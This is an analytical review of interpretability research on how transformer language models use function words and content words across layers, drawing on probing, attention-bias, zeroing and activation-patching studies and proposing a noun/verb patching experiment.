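If function-word slots pass context on to later words, replacing function words should harm a model's predictions more than replacing other words. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They picked a content word, replaced every preposition, article and punctuation mark within a certain distance of it with a newline, and compared the models' predictions of the word before and after. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content tokens.

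They repeated this for 20 or 21 distances of up to 105 tokens and calculated specificity, the proportion of distances at which replacing function tokens did more damage than the control:

| Replaced tokens | OPT-1.3B | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 76% | 35% | 0% |
| Articles | 10% | 35% | 38% |
| Punctuation | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If function and content tokens mattered equally, replacing function tokens would lower the predicted word's probability more at about half of the distances. Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B did so at more than half. In that model, replacing prepositions within five tokens of the predicted word lowered its probability by 0.064, compared with 0.126 for the control. Within fifty tokens, the drops were 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for the control. In the other two models, content tokens usually mattered at least as much as function tokens.

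Even the 76% is less reliable than it looks. The fifty-token window contains the whole forty-five-token window, so the 16 distances that favor prepositions are not 16 independent results. Dangal and Shakya also report that the damage from replacing function tokens varied by up to a factor of two between runs with identical settings. They list a distance of 25 tokens as statistically significant, although the control did slightly more damage at that distance.

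The newline is also a problem, as they acknowledge, because it can itself mark structure. It is one of Zhang and colleagues' function tokens, and the fourth most frequent in their graph. Replacing a preposition with a newline may therefore swap one storage place for another and underestimate the damage from removing the preposition.

Dangal and Shakya attribute the differences between models partly to how each represents position. OPT has a learned vector for each absolute position, while LLaMA encodes the relative distance between tokens within attention, which might make function words less useful as landmarks. But GPT-2 also uses absolute positions and doesn't show OPT's pattern. The three models also differ in size, depth and training data, so the cause is still unclear.

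### Directing more attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya then tried the opposite intervention. Before the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, they added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token, in all heads and layers:

$$A'(q,j) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right)_{q,j}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

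With $\delta = 2$, the strongest setting, attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but predictions hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs.

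Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not how much attention they receive. Their experiment with adding commas between neighboring content words supports this. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the added commas lowered the probability of the predicted word by 0.007, while added content tokens lowered it by 0.029. Each added comma creates a new slot that can take in context, whereas extra attention only changes how strongly the model draws on existing slots. The comparison isn't clean, because the content tokens were inserted at random positions and may have interrupted phrases.

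The failure of extra attention is also weaker evidence than it seems. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where function words were supposed to help most. The net increase of one fifth is also surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales all weights to sum to 1. In a single head, so small an increase would mean that function tokens already received about 80% of the attention. In that case, there was little left to redirect. Otherwise, the intervention may not have worked as intended.

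A more direct test would change what the slots hold while keeping the words and attention scores fixed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this for a single noun when they replaced the slot of *Italy* with that of *France*. A similar test could replace the hidden states of *the*, *of* and commas with those of the same tokens in another text, so that only the context each slot has taken in would change. If this shifted predictions toward the other text more than an equal number of swaps at content words did, the model would be using what function-word slots hold.

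## What word-type differences say about where syntax and word meaning are processed

The January version of the positional-bias paper treats the early advantage of content words as a sign that early layers process the words themselves and deeper layers do something else. Written out as an argument, it looks like this:

1. If content words get more weight than function words at some layer, the model is processing word meaning there.
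2. The scores of the slots at a layer show what that layer processes.
3. So the model processes word meaning in its early layers and does something else in its late layers.

The claim about late layers also depends on the gap closing because of something the model does, but measuring with conductance makes the gap close at the top in any model. The two premises behind the claim about early layers both have problems.

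### Content words carry grammar too

After *The names on the door*, a model should prefer *were* to *was* because *names* is plural. This purely grammatical choice depends on a content word, so a high score for *names* would reflect its grammatical role. Function words also affect meaning. Replacing *on* with *behind* changes where the names are, and adding *not* to a sentence reverses its meaning.

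Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, provide evidence that tasks classed as semantic can depend on either content words or function words. For each of ten tasks, they trained a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's hidden states, and let it learn which tokens to weight. The probe for whether a subject was singular or plural relied on the subject noun or its ending. The probe for whether the two halves of a coordinated sentence had been swapped relied on the conjunction. The benchmark classes both tasks as semantic, though Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that number and tense are arguably grammatical.

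Yang and colleagues found that language models can learn some grammar from text without function words. Their models chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 72.7% of the time after training on natural text and 60.7% after training on text without function words. Guessing would give 50%. But on pairs that test whether a word like *herself* matches its antecedent, both kinds of model scored 94.8%. Yang and colleagues had left pronouns off their list of function words, so the pronouns stayed in the training text, and together with the nouns they were enough for the models to learn this agreement.

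We therefore can't tell from a high score for nouns and verbs which of their properties the model used. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their revised version, noting that grouping words by part of speech misses finer distinctions, such as differences in argument structure or class of word meaning.

### A route of influence, not an operation

The gradient in the conductance formula is a problem for the second premise because it measures what all the higher layers do with a slot. In the two-word network from earlier, the slots at layer 1 score 1 and 2. Suppose we change only layer 2, so that it adds $2h_1$ instead of $0.5h_1$ to the second position. The output becomes $2 + 4 = 6$, and the layer 1 slots now score 4 and 2. The first slot's share has doubled from 1/3 to 2/3, although layer 1 computes the same thing as before.

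A slot's score thus describes the route that influence takes through the network. The score can be high in a layer that only copies the slot. It can also stay the same when a layer processes a word, as probably happens when a layer joins the pieces of a split word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models combine a split word's pieces into a representation of the whole word at its last token, mostly in early and middle layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama2-7B by splitting words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as *poor* into *po* and *or*. They compared the hidden state at the last piece, near the top of the network, with that of the unsplit word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for *poor*, but only 0.48 for *error*, split into *err* and *or*.

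These two words share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, copying the attention output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. If the failed run then produced a hidden state like that of *poor*, the copied vector had carried the necessary information. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than copying any other single component did.

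The next test used pairs of words that share the first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, which both start with *fo*. The attention output at layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while the MLP output at the same layer closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already at that position.

Joining the tokens of a word is lexical processing in the most literal sense, and it happens in particular layers. The attribution studies could easily miss it, though, because they add up the scores of each word's tokens. Suppose a noun's two tokens have shares of 0.06 each before they are joined, and 0.02 and 0.10 afterwards. The noun scores 0.12 both times.

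The method requires a whole-word token for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter couldn't test rare words that the tokenizer always splits. They found the same two steps in all twelve models, but the number of layers these steps took varied, so early layers don't do the same work in every model. The steps took one to five layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating vectors inside attention, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each absolute position.

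### Profiles that survive scrambling

The scrambled story's positional profiles correlate above 0.99 with those of the natural texts. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that linguistic structure does not drive how a layer distributes its score over positions. A layer's profile is therefore not evidence that the layer processes syntax, since the profile is nearly the same when the text has no syntax.

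The correlation isn't a sensitive test, though. A late layer might have 0.82 of its score on the last of ten positions and 0.02 on each of the others. A second profile might also have 0.82 on the last position, but 0.03 on each of positions 1 to 4, 0.01 on each of positions 5 to 8 and 0.02 on position 9. In the second profile, positions 1 to 4 have three times the score of positions 5 to 8, yet the two profiles correlate at 0.999 because the peak dominates the calculation. Grammar could therefore affect how the rest of the score is distributed without noticeably lowering the correlation.

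Despite this result, Rahimi and colleagues explain the word-type differences linguistically. They suggest that function words matter most near the prediction because they connect neighboring words, and that content words matter further back because they help integrate context, particularly in middle layers. They cite probing studies of BERT for the role of the middle layers. The scrambled story could test the first suggestion. If *the* shows the same recency bias in a random list of words, where it connects nothing, its grammatical role can't be the cause.

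### The classical pipeline

The cited probing studies belong to a line of work from 2019 that gave the field its standard account of what happens at different layers. Older language-processing software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examines whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

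They kept BERT fixed and trained a series of probes for each of eight tasks. Each probe could use one more layer than the probe before it. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer for a task is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}} .$$

Probes by Tenney and colleagues identified part of speech earliest in the network, followed by constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. The order of the tasks holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto, the probes first labeled *Toronto* as a place, and changed the label to an organization only after identifying it as the thing being smoked. The semantic role therefore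 came before the correct entity type, a more basic decision.

They also reported that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, where a token's vector contains no context. So for most words, "early syntax" means that the word's usual part of speech is easy to identify from the word itself, which is as much a lexical fact as a syntactic one.

A second study from that year, *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues went back to its results for the 12-layer BERT and listed the layer where each probe did best:

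| Level in the benchmark | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Top-level constituents | 7 |
| Syntactic | Two neighboring words swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Coordinated halves swapped | 9 |
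| Semantic | One word replaced by an odd one | 12 |

Only the surface tasks differ from the rest in their best layer. The rank correlation between a task's level and its best layer is 0.60 across all ten tasks, but 0.27 without the two surface tasks. For some tasks, the best layer also means little because another layer is almost as accurate. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 percentage points.

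Niu and colleagues also reanalyzed the results of Tenney and colleagues. The expected layers follow the pipeline order closely, with a correlation of 0.93. But the largest improvement came within the first four layers for every task, and at the first layer for six of the eight. Semantic tasks get higher expected layers mainly because their remaining improvement is spread more evenly. The data fit a pipeline no better than they fit syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

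Niu and colleagues' probe for the depth of the parse tree was their only one that relied on different words at different layers. On average it drew on prepositions at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7 and nouns at 7.3. Prepositions come before nouns, the reverse of what "content words early" would suggest, but verbs come before pronouns, so the order doesn't separate content words from function words. They don't know why this order would help with tree depth, but it shows that words can differ in the layer where they are most useful for a single syntactic task.

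A more basic weakness of probes, which Tenney and colleagues pointed out, is that finding information in a hidden state doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and found that the syntax probes recovered didn't predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar.

### Larger models and other kinds of evidence

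*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) repeats the analysis on newer decoders with very short texts. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as a church and an organ, were easiest to read at layers 8 to 12, and four-word analogies at layers 10 to 15, which looks like a gradual rise in abstraction.

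The 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B doesn't follow that pattern. The readability of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. The first peak lies at 15 to 20% of the model's depth and the second at 31 to 41%, which is about where the small model has its only peak for relations. Bogdan considers whether there are two parallel hierarchies, one for local context and one for wider context, but calls this speculation.

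The depth at which information appears also depends on the position where the hidden state is read. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and read the hidden state at the last filler word, information about the opening words appeared in deeper layers than it did without the filler, because the model first had to carry it to that position.

The most relevant results on syntax versus word meaning are in a footnote. The difference between past, present and future was easiest to read at layers 3 to 5 of the small model, and errors such as *I are* at layers 3 and 4. The difference between simple and perfect tenses became easier to read up to layer 14, then levelled off. Bogdan considered these tests inconclusive, but they tentatively suggest that some basic grammar is represented at the same depth as the properties of single objects.

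In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that word identity fades with depth. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models to recover the current token from its hidden state. The token was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the end. Averaged sentence vectors also tended to do worse on semantic benchmarks around the middle, so meaning did not simply replace word identity there.

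In another test, a layer succeeded if it placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with mostly the same words but a different meaning. Deeper layers did better, but shared words caused errors at every depth. Late layers therefore retain information about which words the text contains. These tests don't show whether late layers use that information to predict the next word.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened in the models instead of probing them. They deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy after most other changes. Together with measurements of attention and individual neurons, these results led them to propose four stages:

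- *Detokenization*: the model joins nearby tokens into words and names, and attention is at its most local.
- *Feature engineering*: it builds up information about the tokens in context, with little progress toward a prediction.
- *Prediction ensembling*: from about the midpoint, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and they peak at roughly 85% of the depth.
- *Residual sharpening*: in the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them.

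This evidence supports a difference between early and late layers better than the word-type scores do, because it doesn't depend on conductance. But late layers also do lexical processing. A late neuron that raises the probability of *door* is doing lexical work for the next word rather than the current one. The order of the middle layers isn't strict either, since swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting one.

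Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and warn that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular classes. They didn't check whether nouns and determiners pass through the stages at the same depths.

### Attention heads for function words

Yang and colleagues come closest to locating where models use function words. They trained models with GPT-2 Small's 12-layer architecture from scratch on Wikipedia text. For each category of grammatical test, they recorded which attention heads attended most to function words. In models trained on natural text, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of this attention, and the pattern was stable over three training runs.

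The concentration did not develop when Yang and colleagues altered the training text by replacing function words at random, choosing each one according to the following word, or moving them away from the edges of phrases. The models apparently develop such heads when function words are reliable cues to the structure around them.

Yang and colleagues blocked all attention to and from function words during the tests to find out whether the trained models rely on them. This lowered accuracy in most conditions, but the effect varied between runs. Deleting the words lowered accuracy more, perhaps because deletion also changes the positions of the remaining words. Both interventions affect the whole network, so they don't show that function words matter specifically in layers 3 and 4. Blocking attention in one layer at a time would test this better.

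### Zeroing hidden states in BERT

Liu and colleagues, who found that the "repelling magnets" in early layers were mostly function words, also compared layers in an experiment. They fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for sentiment analysis, then replaced the hidden states of strong magnets with zeros at one layer. They chose repelling magnets in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random tokens.

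| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| 12 | 92.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 69.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT handles syntax early and semantics late, but the drop in tagging performance to 7% in the early layers is almost too large to support this. Tenney and colleagues found that about 89% of tags can be read from words without any context, so losing the function words shouldn't lower performance that far when the nouns and verbs still have their own vectors. More likely, the zeros disrupted the network in some general way. The analysis also includes the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input, and some of the zeroed tokens may have been these.

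The late result has the opposite problem. The intervention seems to have reached too few tokens in the tagging model to show that late layers are unimportant for syntax. No later layer can repair a token zeroed at layer 12, so that token should normally lose its tag, yet zeroing random tokens lowered tagging accuracy by only about two points. (The paper gives the unmodified accuracy as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but the tagging model reached 94.9% even with tokens zeroed, so the two figures are probably reversed.)

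### How early grammar and early content words can both hold

The claims that early layers process syntax and that they favor content words are compatible, because the first is about what a slot contains or where attention goes, and the second is about how much a slot contributes to the prediction. At layer 3, for example, the slot of *door* can contain the information that *door* is a noun and also contribute more to the prediction than the slot of *the*.

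The two can support each other, because attention can move information from a function word into a content word's slot. If a head at layer 3 attends from *door* to *the*, it may add the information that *door* belongs to a definite noun phrase. Conductance then counts any later use of this information toward *door*. The slot of *the* scores low although *the* has influence, because part of its contribution has already moved to *door*, as in the original two-word network.

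As a control, Busigin and Pinter measured this kind of transfer by applying their layer 1 attention patch to ordinary pairs such as *the cat* and *a cat*, using a similarity measure suited to both these pairs and split words. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. So some information from the article reaches the noun's slot by the second layer of Llama2-7B, but joining the pieces of a word depends on that layer's attention about eight times as much. In small models like those of Yang and colleagues, more of this processing might happen in layers 3 and 4.

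### Patching the word and its role separately

A better test of the original inference would change a word's identity and its grammatical role independently. English makes this possible because many words can be nouns or verbs:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| *drink* | *Anna wanted the drink and* | *Anna wanted to drink and* |
| *walk* | *Anna wanted the walk and* | *Anna wanted to walk and* |

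The critical word is always the fourth. One would read the model's prediction after *and*. To measure the word's role, one would compare the probability of a verb, which should follow *to drink and*, with that of a determiner, which is more likely after *the drink and*. To measure its identity, one would compare the probabilities of words associated with drinking and words associated with walking.

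Copying the slot of *walk* from *to walk and* into *to drink and* changes the word but not its role. Copying the slot of *drink* from *to drink and* into *the drink and* changes the role but not the word. If $s$ is the log of the relevant probability ratio, the effect of a copy at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = \frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{target}}},$$

where the source is the sentence that supplies the hidden state and the target is the one that receives it. A value of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means the model now predicts as it would for the source.

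Before the first layer, copying *drink* onto *drink* has no effect because the starting vectors are identical. The role effect can appear only after attention has moved information about *to* or *the* into that position, whereas the identity effect is present from the start. Both effects must return to zero at the final layer, where no information can pass from the fourth word to *and*, so a difference between the two curves would be more informative than a decline toward the top, which would not be informative by itself.

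Copying whole hidden states shows where information is, but not which layer put it there. To find that layer, one would copy only a single layer's attention or MLP output, as Busigin and Pinter did. If the inference is right, outputs that change the word's identity should have their largest effects in early layers, and outputs that change its role in later ones. If both effects peak in the same layers, those layers process words and grammar together. Computing conductance on the same sentences would show whether a slot's score follows either effect.

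One weakness of this design is that *drink* means slightly different things as a noun and as a verb. Invented words would avoid this problem, but the tokenizer would split them into pieces, and the model would combine those pieces in some of the same layers where it works out whether the word is a noun or a verb.

Such a test would also need several models, because results can differ between them. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used similar copying to trace how information moves from a sentence to the full stop after it. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic puzzles, replaced the hidden state of the first full stop with one from another puzzle, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In GPT-2, the copying worked best at layer 4. In the DeepSeek model, it worked about 60% of the time at layer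 4 and about 20% at most other layers. In the Gemma model, it had almost no effect at any layer.

They also zeroed either only the full stops and question marks or every other token. The full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Models that differ this much in how they use punctuation may well also differ in which layers they combine *to* with *drink*.
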